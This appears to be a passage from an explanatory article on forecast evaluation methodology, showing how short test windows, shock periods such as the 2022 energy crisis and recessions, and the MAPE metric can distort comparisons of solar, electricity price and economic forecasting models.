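Forecasts therefore still improve each year when researchers measure errors against a benchmark. An increase of 1.2 to 1.8 points a year means the error ratio fell by 0.12 to 0.18 over a decade. The ratio largely adjusts for easy forecasting conditions, so this is better evidence of progress than the earlier study offers.

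The improvement is oddly timed, though. In a more flexible model that allows curved relationships, skill scores rose by about 3 points between 2006 and 2019, then by 10 points between 2021 and 2022. Most of that jump comes from a term that applies only to papers using plain persistence, the easiest of the three benchmarks to beat. For forecasts of panel output more than about six hours ahead, scored against either of the other benchmarks, the flexible model contains no year effect. Its fitting procedure drops small effects, so this does not rule out slow progress, but the recent acceleration depends heavily on the papers that used plain persistence.

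The flexible model also shows where test length matters. For horizons under 345 minutes and tests under 183 days, it raises the predicted skill score by

$$0.000283 \times (345 - \text{horizon in minutes}) \times (183 - \text{test days})$$

For forecasts one hour ahead, a one-day test adds 14.7 percentage points to the skill score and a 90-day test adds 7.5, while tests of 183 days or more add nothing. A model that scores 10% in a six-month test would therefore be expected to score about 25% in a one-day test. Easy weather also makes the benchmark more accurate, so it can't fully explain this difference. That makes it more plausible that authors' choice of dates, or journals' choice of papers, is part of the cause.

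For longer horizons, the linear regression shows the opposite: skill is higher in longer tests. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that the benchmark forecasts do worse in long tests at these horizons. Dividing by a benchmark also doesn't remove every difference between locations. For example, skill scores for forecasts up to an hour ahead were 20 points lower in polar climates than in warm temperate ones.

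Nguyen and Müsgens later extended the work to 500 articles and 5,823 observations. In their 2025 conference abstract, *Forecasting Solar PV*, they again report substantial progress over time, fastest in recent years and at shorter horizons. They also repeat the warning about cherry picking and call at least one year of test data essential.

### Electricity price tests, from three days to two years

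Electricity price forecasters use equally varied tests. *A Review of Recent Trends in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), published in December 2025, covers studies since 2023 that use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. The reviewer names short tests as one of the main weaknesses of this work. These are some of the tests in the reviewed studies:

| Market | Length of test |
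|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 days, December 29 to 31 |
| New South Wales, Australia | 12 days, in four three-day stretches, one per season |
| PJM, in the eastern United States | 4 weeks, one per season |
| India | about 37 days |
| India, in another study | 146 days |
| Poland | about 16 months |
| Nord Pool (Nordic countries), PJM, Belgium, France and Germany | nearly 2 years |

The last test covers the same five markets as an open benchmark by Jesús Lago and colleagues.

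The number of forecasts is a poor measure of how much a test covers. The 37-day Indian test contains about 3,500 prices because the market sets a price every fifteen minutes. But prices in neighboring quarter-hours move together, and all of them come from one part of one year. *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026), a study of electricity demand, notes that its forecasts start every hour and overlap, so a complete test window holds only about five independent week-long blocks.

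Errors also vary with the season, and the pattern differs from place to place. In the Polish study, the RMSE was 94 zloty per megawatt-hour in spring and 201 in summer. Had the researchers tested the model only in spring, they would have reported less than half of its summer error. In New England, a study of the prices paid to power plants for helping to keep the grid stable found the lowest errors in summer and the highest in winter. The ranking of models also changed with the season. A GRU, a type of neural network similar to an LSTM, had a lower MAPE than the LSTM in spring, summer and fall, but a higher one in winter. Readers therefore can't adjust for season by assuming that one part of the year is always easier to forecast.

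Tests that sample every season can still be too easy. In one study, the researchers took one month from each season, fitted their models on the first three weeks of each month and tested them on the fourth. The models never had to forecast one season using data from another. A company would have to do this at the start of winter unless it used data from the previous year. The reviewer suggests testing the use of previous-year data by fitting a model on one year's season and forecasting the same season a year later.

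The review includes a long table of errors from these studies, but the reviewer warns that readers cannot compare them directly because the markets and test dates differ. The reviewer still suggests using the table as a general guide to whether a new model is competitive, and compares error levels across markets, although both uses require comparing the errors directly.

### Why short tests tend to give low errors

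A short test produces a high error if it falls in the hardest season. If researchers picked their test weeks at random, their MAE would on average match the MAE for the full year. Published one-day tests have much lower errors than longer ones, so something other than test length must explain the difference.

Most short tests contain no rare events. Suppose a model's error is 5 on ordinary days and 40 on one day in fifty, with bad days falling at random. Over the long run its MAE is 5.7 and its RMSE is 7.5, but both are 5 in a test with no bad days.

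| Length of test | Chance that it contains no bad day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% |
| 1 week | 87% |
| 90 days | 16% |
| 1 year | less than 0.1% |

In 87% of one-week tests, the MAE and RMSE are both 5, below their long-run values. The remaining tests have very high errors, which raise the average MAE to its long-run value of 5.7. The average RMSE is only 6.5, because taking the square root within each week shrinks the few very large values. A typical short test therefore understates both measures, and short tests understate RMSE even on average.

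In this example, random one-day tests would lower the average RMSE by 24%, from 7.5 to 5.7. The one-day tests in the solar papers had errors about 73% lower than the other tests. Rare events would have to be far more extreme than in the example to explain such a gap, so those papers' test days were probably not a random sample.

Short tests also give authors more periods to choose from. A year of data contains 365 possible one-day tests but only one full-year test. On a cloudless day, solar output follows the sun's path and almost any model does well, so an author who tests on a clear day will report a low error.

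None of this proves that researchers chose dates to flatter their models, and Nguyen and Müsgens raise this only as a possibility. Many researchers have little data. The 37-day Indian test, for example, used 30% of a four-month dataset, a conventional share to hold back for testing. Other papers include a single day to illustrate what a forecast looks like. Selective publication may also lower the reported errors. If many teams tested equally good models, each over one day, their errors might range from 3% to 17%. The teams that got 17% might extend their tests or never publish, while those that got 3% would submit their papers. The average published error would then be too low even though no team had selected its dates.

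If researchers chose split dates after seeing their results, errors would be higher on other dates that they had data for but did not report. The meta-analyses contain only reported errors, so testing this needs other kinds of study.

### One year as a minimum

The solar meta-analyses and the electricity price review recommend testing for at least a year because sunlight, temperature and electricity demand follow yearly cycles. In the flexible solar model, test length stopped having an effect at about six months, but a six-month test is safe only if it covers the full range of conditions. A test from December to June includes both the lowest and the highest sun, whereas one from April to September misses winter. A full year includes every season whatever its starting date, so researchers have one less choice that could favor their model.

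One year is still a small sample, because it contains each season only once. A mild winter or stable fuel prices can make a twelve-month test easy, and a shock can make it very hard. Longer tests have a drawback too. The price reviewer notes that a model fitted on old data may become less accurate as the market changes, and recommends refitting it from time to time. This may be one reason errors in the solar data kept rising with test length beyond the first year.

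Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that keep adding new dates. *Energy-Arena* (2026) introduces one for electricity prices, demand and renewable generation, arguing that a fixed dataset covers only one historical period while energy markets keep changing. Such benchmarks need time to reach the one-year minimum. *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark for next-day forecasts in European power markets, had covered only one season by November 2026, so its leading models had not yet been tested there on a full year.

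## What shock periods do to a comparison

A year of test dates covers every season but may not include a shock period. In a shock period, such as a recession, pandemic or energy crisis, the series departs sharply from its past behavior. A few such months can account for most of the test error, so leaving them out lowers the reported error and may change which model ranks first.

### One bad month in twelve

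Suppose a model's average error is 4% in eleven months of a year and 60% in the twelfth, when a war interrupts gas supplies. Over the whole year the average is

$$\frac{11 \times 4 + 60}{12} = 8.7\%$$

Authors who leave out the twelfth month can report 4% for the same forecasts.

In a second example, model A is better in calm months and model B is better in the shock.

| | Model A | Model B | Winner |
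|---|---|---|---|
| Error in each of 11 calm months | 3% | 5% | A |
| Error in the shock month | 90% | 50% | B |
| Average error over the year | 10.25% | 8.75% | B |
| Average error without the shock month | 3% | 5% | A |
| Root mean squared error over the year | 26.1% | 15.2% | B |

Model B beats model A over the full year, by 15% on average error and 42% on RMSE, but A beats B if the shock month is left out.

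As in the earlier example, the better choice depends on how often shocks come. The two models are equally good when one month in 21 is a shock month. B is better for a user who expects one shock month a year, and A is better for one who expects a shock month every five years, unless a very large error would do that user more harm than many small ones.

### Electricity prices before, during and after the energy crisis

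The same reversal occurs in real data. German day-ahead prices, which an auction sets for each hour of the following day, averaged about €40 per megawatt-hour until late 2021. They rose above €800 in 2022 and have averaged slightly under €100 since 2023, according to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting* (2024).

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, propose a model that adds a small neural network to a linear regression and combines several versions of the result. They benchmark it against a larger neural network, a linear model that discards unhelpful inputs, and an additive model, which fits a smooth curve to each input and sums the curves. Their main test runs from January 2023 to January 2025. It leaves out the crisis because they used the two years before the test to choose the model's settings. In that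 test, their best version's MAE for Germany was 17% lower than the larger neural network's.

They also ran a three-year test that includes the crisis and reported the errors for each part separately. The last two columns of the table below show the averages of those errors, weighted by the number of days in each part.

| MAE, € per megawatt-hour | Before: Jan–Aug 2021 | Crisis: Sep 2021–mid-Jan 2023 | After: to mid-Jan 2024 | All three years | Without the crisis |
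|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combined model | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 | 16.2 | 9.4 |
| Larger neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 | 20.9 | 13.4 |
| Linear model | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 | 22.2 | 13.5 |
| Additive model | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

Every model's error was four to five times as large during the crisis as before it. The best benchmark is the larger neural network over all three years, but the additive model if the crisis is left out. The new model has the lowest error either way. Leaving out the crisis would have made its lead over the best benchmark look somewhat larger, at 27% instead of 22%. The new model also did better during the crisis itself, when its error was 18% below the larger neural network's.

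The larger neural network ranked last of the three benchmarks in the year after the crisis but first of the three in the main test, which starts on the same day and runs a year longer. The extra year may explain some of the difference, but the network's setup also differed. For the three-year test, El Mahtout and Ziel chose its settings on data from before 2021 and refitted it each day on one year of prices instead of two. A shock can thus affect a comparison through the data used for fitting, even on test dates that come after it.

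Harkin and Liu (2024), in *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*, tested eleven types of model on Ireland's electricity market in each quarter from early 2020 to September 2022. The lowest MAE in a quarter rose from 7.50 to 37.15, while the ratio of the best model's error to the naive forecast's rose only from 0.61 to 0.79. By the same split as before, harder conditions account for about 84% of the increase in MAE. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) cautions that relative measures for 2022 divide by a much larger naive error or, for percentage errors, by a much higher price.

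The winner in Ireland changed too. Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, won four of the first five quarters, and linear models won five of the last six. But Harkin and Liu chose the input variables and many of the model settings by checking accuracy on January to September 2022, which they also used as test quarters. They selected the inputs with a linear regression, which may have favored linear models.

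Herczeg, Csiszárik-Kocsir and Pintér (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Electricity Price Forecasting Models*, found an even sharper reversal in monthly prices averaged across the European Union. In the two years before the crisis, a regression on fuel prices and renewable output had an MAE of 2.7, compared with 11.1 for a time series model with similar inputs. During the crisis, the regression's MAE was 73.4 and the time series model's was 33.4. This evidence is weaker because each period has only 24 months and both models use the gas price of the month they are forecasting, which a real forecaster would not know yet.

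### Calm periods reduce errors and advantages

Fluctuations in American output and inflation became much smaller in the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007), James Stock and Mark Watson found that the errors of even simple inflation forecasts had fallen sharply, but that inflation had become harder to forecast in the sense that models using additional information no longer improved much on forecasts from inflation's own past.

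The main example was the Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment or other measures of how busy the economy is. It had improved inflation forecasts in the 1970s and early 1980s, but Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had already reported in 2001 that, from 1984 on, its forecasts were less accurate than one that repeated the average inflation rate of the previous twelve months.

A Phillips curve paper that tested on the 1990s could therefore report much lower errors than one that tested on the 1970s, even though its model improved less on the naive forecast. In the earlier identity, the naive error fell while the error ratio rose to about 1 or above. In a later survey, Stock and Watson described the performance of Phillips curve forecasts as episodic, meaning better than a good simple forecast in some periods and worse in others. Their preliminary evidence suggested that the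 model helps most when unemployment is far from its normal level, which often happens during or after a recession.

### Gains that come from shocks

Leaving out a shock can also remove the only dates on which a model was better. The best-known case concerns the equity premium, the return on shares above that on a safe investment such as Treasury bills. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch published a large comparison of proposed predictors of the premium in 2008 and extended it to newer ones in a 2024 retest. Their benchmark forecast was the average premium up to the forecast date. According to Rossi's summary of the 2008 result, most models that had done well in the past, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than this average.

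An author whose test began in 1970 could thus report a gain over the whole period even if the model had done worse than the benchmark in most of those years. Even a real gain might not last, because investors who learn of a pattern trade on it, and their trading can remove it.

Researchers who study the equity premium usually report an out-of-sample $R^2$ ($R^2_{\text{OOS}}$). It is a skill score like the one in the solar papers, but calculated from mean squared errors, and a positive value means that the model beat the historical average. Aarab (2019), in *The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model*, calculated it for monthly American returns from 1980 to 2017. One of his predictors, which merges sixteen financial and economic series into a single index, had an $R^2_{\text{OOS}}$ of 0.31% over the whole period, 5.24% in recessions and −1.36% in expansions. These figures imply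 that recessions contained about a quarter of the benchmark's squared error, so the predictor's gain in those months slightly outweighed its loss in the rest.

Aarab's results also depend on how he defines bad times. Another of his indexes, built to track future returns more closely, had an $R^2_{\text{OOS}}$ of 5.99% in recessions and 1.45% in expansions. He also split the same forecasts by whether long-term interest rates had been at or below short-term ones at some point in the previous nine months, as often happens shortly before a recession. The index's $R^2_{\text{OOS}}$ was −7.86% in these "down" months and 4.31% in the others. Only the second definition was available to forecasters at the time, since economists date American recessions after the fact.

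Forecasts of economic output show a similar pattern. Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter compared models of American GDP growth over 1992–2011 for a 2013 handbook chapter, and scored recessions and expansions separately. All the models tended to have larger errors in recessions, but that was also when the more sophisticated ones improved most on a simple autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values. In expansions, the more sophisticated models were often no better than the autoregression, or worse.

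Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, checked whether this holds beyond GDP. They forecast 216 quarterly American series, including employment, prices, interest rates and housing, from 1985 to 2018. Their factor model adds five factors, which are common movements extracted from 102 of the series, to an autoregression. The benchmark is the autoregression alone. The table gives the share of series on which the factor model had the lower RMSE.

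| Horizon | All quarters | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| 2 quarters | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| 4 quarters | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

Over all quarters, the factor model seems about as good as the benchmark, but it is clearly better in recessions and worse in expansions. At the four-quarter horizon, it was significantly better in a Diebold–Mariano test for 48% of the series in recessions and 20% in expansions.

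For hours worked, the factor model's error ratio four quarters ahead was 0.89 over all quarters, a statistically significant gain. The ratio was 0.75 in recessions and 1.20 in expansions. These figures imply that recession quarters accounted for about 73% of the benchmark's squared error, although they made up less than a fifth of the test. A business that used the factor model would have had worse forecasts most of the time and much better ones in three recessions.

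The gain did not extend to every series. For consumer prices one quarter ahead, the factor model's error was about equal to the benchmark's in expansions and 34% higher in recessions. Before testing, the researchers also replaced outliers in both the predictors and the series they were forecasting. They replaced any value more than six interquartile ranges from the median with the median of the previous five values. This affected less than 0.25% of the data, but such values are likely to be concentrated in shocks, and the size of the recession gains may depend on them.

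### Plotting the cumulated error differences

An average can't tell a reader whether a model won steadily or in one burst. Siliverstovs and Wochner address this with a plot that builds on the work of Goyal and Welch. At each date they subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's, and then keep a running total:

$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(e_{\text{benchmark},t}^2 - e_{\text{model},t}^2\right)$$

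The line rises on dates when the model was more accurate than the benchmark and falls on dates when it was less accurate. An invented example covers eight quarters, with a recession in the fifth and sixth.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's squared error | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
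| Difference | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 7 | 5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Running total | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 10.8 |

The line ends well above zero, and the model's RMSE is 19% lower than the benchmark's. But the line falls in six of the eight quarters, and the whole gain comes from the recession. Readers can also use the plot to check other test periods, because the line's rise or fall between two dates is the model's total advantage or disadvantage in a test on those dates alone. A test that started in quarter 7 would have favored the benchmark.

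Siliverstovs and Wochner found that large, temporary differences in forecast accuracy dominate small, steady ones. In the long expansions of the 1990s and 2010s, the differences stayed close to zero for most series. In 76–78% of series, the comparison gave the same result for the whole period as for recessions. Temporary differences can also count against a model. For about half of the price series, the factor model matched the benchmark except on a few dates, when it did much worse.

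Large squared errors dominate the plot, as they dominate RMSE. One large step in the line is therefore a reason to look at what happened on that date and ask whether the model would respond as well to the next shock.

### Why accuracy can change when the relationship does not

Forecasters often explain a change in accuracy by a structural break, meaning that the relationship between a predictor and the series has changed. Rossi shows that such a break is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. A simplified version of her examples uses one predictor, $x$:

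$$y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable noise, and both $x$ and $\varepsilon$ average zero. A benchmark that always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of $\beta^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of $x$ and $\varepsilon$. A model that knows $\beta$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

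| | $\beta$ | $\sigma_x^2$ | $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ | Benchmark's squared error | Model's squared error | Ratio of RMSEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Relationship changes, predictor calms down | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Predictor swings widely | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Predictor barely moves | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the second row, $\beta$ doubles but neither forecast's error changes, so a break can leave the comparison unchanged. In the last two rows, the model's advantage grows or nearly vanishes even though $\beta$ stays at 1, so the comparison can also change without a break. In practice a model must estimate $\beta$, so a real break would raise its error until it had enough new data to update the estimate.

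These rows suggest one explanation for the evidence on inflation and recessions. When unemployment and output hardly move, they carry little information about the future, and a model that uses them can do little better than a simple forecast. In a recession they move a lot, and the same model can do much better. In calm times, errors in estimating the model's parameters may also outweigh its small true advantage.

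Rossi concludes that researchers who care about forecasting should test forecast errors, not model parameters, for changes over time. If they test only the parameters, they may find a break that does not harm the forecasts, or miss a large change in accuracy.

### The fluctuation test

A plot of error differences almost always has rises and falls, some of which are chance. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published a test in 2010 that checks whether any of them is too large to be chance. It uses the same loss differences as the Diebold–Mariano test but calculates the statistic on successive stretches of dates:

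1. Calculate the loss difference at every test date, for example the benchmark's squared error minus the model's.
2. Choose a window of $m$ consecutive forecasts, such as 36 months.
3. Divide the average difference in the first window by its standard error, corrected for correlation between nearby dates.
4. Move the window forward one date, recalculate, and repeat to the end of the test period.
5. Plot each statistic at the middle of its window.
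6. Compare the largest value, ignoring its sign, with the critical value for the test. If it is larger, reject the hypothesis that the two forecasts were equally accurate throughout.

The critical value must be higher than the usual 1.96, because the researcher looks at many windows and one of them may be extreme by chance. It is about 3 for a 5% test when each window covers 30% of the forecasts.

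Suppose a researcher has 120 monthly forecasts. The average loss difference is 0.6 in favor of the model for the first 60 months and 0.6 in favor of the benchmark for the last 60, with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between months. Over all 120 months, the average difference and the Diebold–Mariano statistic are both zero. In a 36-month window within the first half, the statistic is $0.6/(1/\sqrt{36}) = 3.6$, which exceeds the critical value. The full-sample test finds no difference in accuracy, while the fluctuation test detects that the model was more accurate at first and the benchmark later.

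Rossi applies the fluctuation test to forecasts of monthly changes in the exchange rate between the British pound and the US dollar. The test compares a model based on the difference between the two countries' interest rates with a random walk, which forecasts no change. Since 1973, the interest-rate model's mean squared error is 0.0249, against 0.0245 for the random walk, and the difference is not significant in full-sample tests. In the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model forecast better than the random walk in the mid-1980s but not afterward.

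Her results for yearly stock returns depend on the benchmark. Five of the six predictors beat a random walk in some periods, especially in the 1950s, but none beat the historical average in any period.

Bias can average out in the same way. Rossi examined inflation forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and by a panel of professional forecasters. Both groups forecast too low in the 1970s and too high for the two decades after 1980. These errors canceled out, so a standard test on the full sample found no sign of bias, with p-values of about 0.8. A version of the rolling test rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

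Short windows give noisy statistics, but a three-month shock may have little effect on the statistic for a five-year window. Because the window length affects the results, the researcher should fix it before looking at them. Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a separate test for a single, abrupt reversal. Both tests describe past errors, so neither shows which model will do better next.

If accuracy switches back and forth with market conditions, the fluctuation test may miss it. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, therefore group the dates by an observable condition instead of by calendar time:

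$$d_t = \mu + \theta \cdot \mathbf{1}(S_t \le \gamma) + u_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the loss difference, $S_t$ is the condition, such as stock market volatility, and $\gamma$ is the level at which accuracy changes. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when $S_t$ is at or below $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise. The test tries many values of $\gamma$ and corrects for doing so. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in all conditions, $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both zero.

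Applied to American stock returns from 1940 to 2017, this test showed that models with economic predictors did significantly worse than a simple average when markets were volatile, which differs from the recession pattern. In calm markets, the long-term bond yield and the gap between long and short interest rates gave small improvements. Volatile months and recession months overlap only partly, and this study and Aarab's use different benchmarks and ways of fitting, so both findings can be right. But together they rule out a general rule that predictors of stock returns improve forecasts in bad times.

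### Leaving a shock out of the fitting data

The pandemic made many economists ask whether to discard the data from 2020. A researcher can drop those dates from the data used to fit a model or from the dates used to score it, and the arguments for each choice are different.

Extreme values can dominate a model's estimated coefficients. American unemployment rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020, when a typical monthly change had been 0.1 or 0.2. In a simple regression through the origin, least squares weights each observation by the square of its predictor. If the predictor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over 300 ordinary months and then takes the value 30 in one month, that month has a weight of 900, against 300 for all the others together. If the slope is 0.5 in the ordinary months and 2 in the extreme one, the estimate is about 1.6, much closer to the slope in the extreme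 month.

Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song dealt with this by leaving a few months of extreme data out of the estimation and otherwise keeping their pre-pandemic model. Their 2021 paper, *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, uses a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts each of several series from the recent values of all of them. The model forecast the second quarter of 2020 poorly, but its later forecasts were about as accurate as the median of a panel of professional forecasters. They recommended dropping the extreme months as a simple alternative to modeling them.

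Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022), kept the data from the extreme pandemic months but allowed for much larger shocks in those months, which gives them less weight in the estimation. They agreed that dropping the months may be acceptable for estimating a model's parameters, but objected to it for forecasting, because a model estimated without the largest recent shocks greatly understates uncertainty about the future.

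The two papers disagree more about the range around the central forecast than about the central forecast itself. Neither gives a reason to leave the pandemic out when scoring forecasts. Schorfheide and Song reported their poor forecast for the second quarter of 2020 along with the better ones.

The energy crisis raises a different problem. Electricity prices did not return to their old level, so the data from before the shock may be what misleads. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) explains that a shorter fitting period contains fewer outdated gas prices but makes the estimates less certain. In the third quarter of 2022, Harkin and Liu's best linear model had an MAE of 37.15 when they fitted it to the previous six months and 47.45 when they fitted it to the previous year. The six-month version was 21% better than the naive forecast, and the one-year version was 1% worse. Because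 the model and test dates were the same, the choice of fitting data alone determined whether the model beat the benchmark.

### Leaving a shock out of the test

The best argument for dropping a shock from the test is that it is a single event. In the earlier example, model B came out ahead for the year because of one month. A Diebold–Mariano test on the twelve absolute errors gives a statistic of only 0.45, far too small to show that B is better. A model could not have predicted from the history of an economic series that governments were about to close shops and schools, so a low error in that month may be luck. Many users would also have relied on judgment instead of their model. For a researcher who wants to know which model is better in ordinary months, a lockdown adds a lot of noise and little information.

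But people also have to use forecasts during shocks. An electricity company can't leave 2022 out of its accounts, and a central bank's largest forecast errors are likely to come when the economy changes suddenly. The crisis took up 502 of the 1,095 days in El Mahtout and Ziel's three-year test, too long to count as a single outlier.

Dropping dates because the outcome was extreme also favors models that never forecast extremes. Suppose a model warns of ten price spikes, and five of them occur. If the researcher removes the five days with spikes, only the model's five false alarms remain. A rival that never forecasts a spike has no false alarms, and the five spikes it missed are no longer counted.

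Authors must also decide when a shock starts and ends, and they may do so after seeing the errors. El Mahtout and Ziel date the energy crisis from September 2021 to mid-January 2023, while Herczeg and colleagues date it from June 2021 to May 2023. Both choices are reasonable, but the second period is about seven months longer, which is enough to affect the average error.

A shock is a single event, which is a good reason to distrust a ranking that depends on it but a weaker reason to delete the shock dates, because a ranking from calm months alone doesn't show how the models behave under stress. El Mahtout and Ziel's table gives each model's error before, during and after the crisis, which removes the need to choose between keeping and deleting those dates.

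## What MAPE rewards and hides

The energy crisis tables give errors in euros, but many papers instead report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual value. This makes the result easy to read, but it also changes which forecasts score well and can make a shock period look easier to forecast than a calm one.

### Why MAPE is popular

MAPE has no units, so a manager can understand "our forecasts miss by 4% on average" without knowing the product. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists four surveys of how businesses and other organizations score their forecasts. In the 1982 survey, 9% of respondents used absolute percentage errors. In the other three, from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% used them, a larger share than used either absolute or squared errors.

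Percentages also help researchers average over many series, because with MAE or RMSE the series with large numbers dominate the average. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) gives an example from the first M competition, which tested forecasting methods on 1,001 series. One researcher declared a method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE, but another later showed that five of the series had dominated the RMSE ranking. The competition's main measure was MAPE, which most textbooks still recommended in 2006, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

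### Values at or near zero

MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero, and it can become very large if one is close to zero. Suppose a model forecasts electricity prices for ten hours. In nine of them the price is €50 and the forecast misses by €4, or 8%. The table shows how MAPE depends on the tenth hour.

| Tenth hour | Actual price | Forecast | Percentage error | MAPE, all ten hours | MAE, all ten hours |
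|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price | 50 | 46 | 8% | 8.0% | 4.0 |
| Price near zero | 0.50 | 4.50 | 800% | 87.2% | 4.0 |
| Price spike | 500 | 200 | 60% | 13.2% | 33.6 |

A €4 forecast error in one very cheap hour makes the MAPE eleven times as large, while a €300 error during a price spike adds only about 5 percentage points.

Irish electricity prices fell below zero in every year from 2019 to 2022 and peaked at €705 per megawatt-hour in 2022. Harkin and Liu left MAPE out of their study of these prices because it handles spikes and near-zero prices badly and favors methods that forecast too low.

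Zeros are also common in share returns and in the sales of slow-moving products. Some software skips them when calculating MAPE. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the score then excludes forecast errors on days with no sales.

Percentage errors also make sense only if zero means "none". If the temperature is 10°C and the forecast was 12°C, the error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast is 53.6°F and the actual temperature is 50°F, so the error is 7.2%.

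Even without zeros, a few small actual values can account for much of the average. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, studied 412 sales series from a consumer goods manufacturer. Software forecast each product's sales for the next month, and experts could then adjust the forecast. Where experts made adjustments, the software's original forecasts had a MAPE of 47.9%, which fell to 34.5% after a 2% trim of extreme values.

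### Why low forecasts score better

If a series is always positive, a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, but a forecast that is too high can miss by any percentage. When the actual value is 20, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 100 has an error of 400%.

For a known actual value, misses of the same size have the same percentage error: 90 and 110 are both 10% away from 100. The bias arises because the forecaster doesn't know the actual value in advance, and a miss of a given size produces a larger percentage error when that value turns out to be low. A forecast of 100 for an actual 150 has an error of 33%, but a forecast of 150 for an actual 100 has an error of 50%. The direction is easy to confuse, and the statistician Rob Hyndman admits in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, that he and Anne Koehler got it the wrong way around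 in their 2006 paper on error measures.

Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 200. The table gives the expected score of four forecasts, including the mean, 116.7.

| Forecast | MAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **41.7%** | 66.7 | 91.3 |
| 100 | 50.0% | **50.0** | 64.5 |
| 116.7 | 63.9% | 55.6 | **62.4** |
| 200 | 133.3% | 83.3 | 104.1 |

The forecast of 50, the lowest possible demand, has the lowest MAPE. The median has the lowest MAE, and the mean has the lowest RMSE. All four forecasts use the same information about demand and differ only in the single number chosen to represent it.

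A general rule follows from writing out the expected percentage error. Let $p(y)$ be the probability density of the outcome $y$, and let $f$ be the forecast:

$$E\left|\frac{Y-f}{Y}\right| = \int_0^\infty |y-f|\,\frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy = c\int_0^\infty |y-f|\,g(y)\,dy$$

$$\text{where}\quad g(y)=\frac{p(y)}{c\,y} \quad\text{and}\quad c=\int_0^\infty \frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy$$

The constant $c$ makes $g$ integrate to one, so $g$ is the original probability distribution with each outcome reweighted by one over its value. The last integral is the mean absolute error under $g$. A distribution's median minimizes its mean absolute error, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median of $g$. In the example, the weights 1/50, 1/100 and 1/200 are in the ratio 4:2:1, so the outcome 50 has four-sevenths of the total weight and is the median.

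Because the reweighting favors small outcomes, this forecast is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower, as *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, suits many positive series and is a useful example. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the median outcome is 100, the scores are as follows:

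| Forecast | MAPE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted median, 77.9 | 38.3% | 47.5 |
| Median, 100 | 43.4% | 43.4 |
| Mean, 113.3 | 50.5% | 44.7 |

A researcher who replaced the mean with the reweighted median could report a 24% lower MAPE without knowing anything more about the future, but MAE would be 6% higher.

De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that minimizing MAPE is equivalent to minimizing a weighted MAE, so standard software can fit a model this way with suitable weights. If authors fit their own model to minimize MAPE and their rivals' models to minimize squared errors, part of the reported gain in MAPE comes from the difference in fitting, even if they did not intend to mislead. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare models on MAE but fit only the proposed model to absolute errors.

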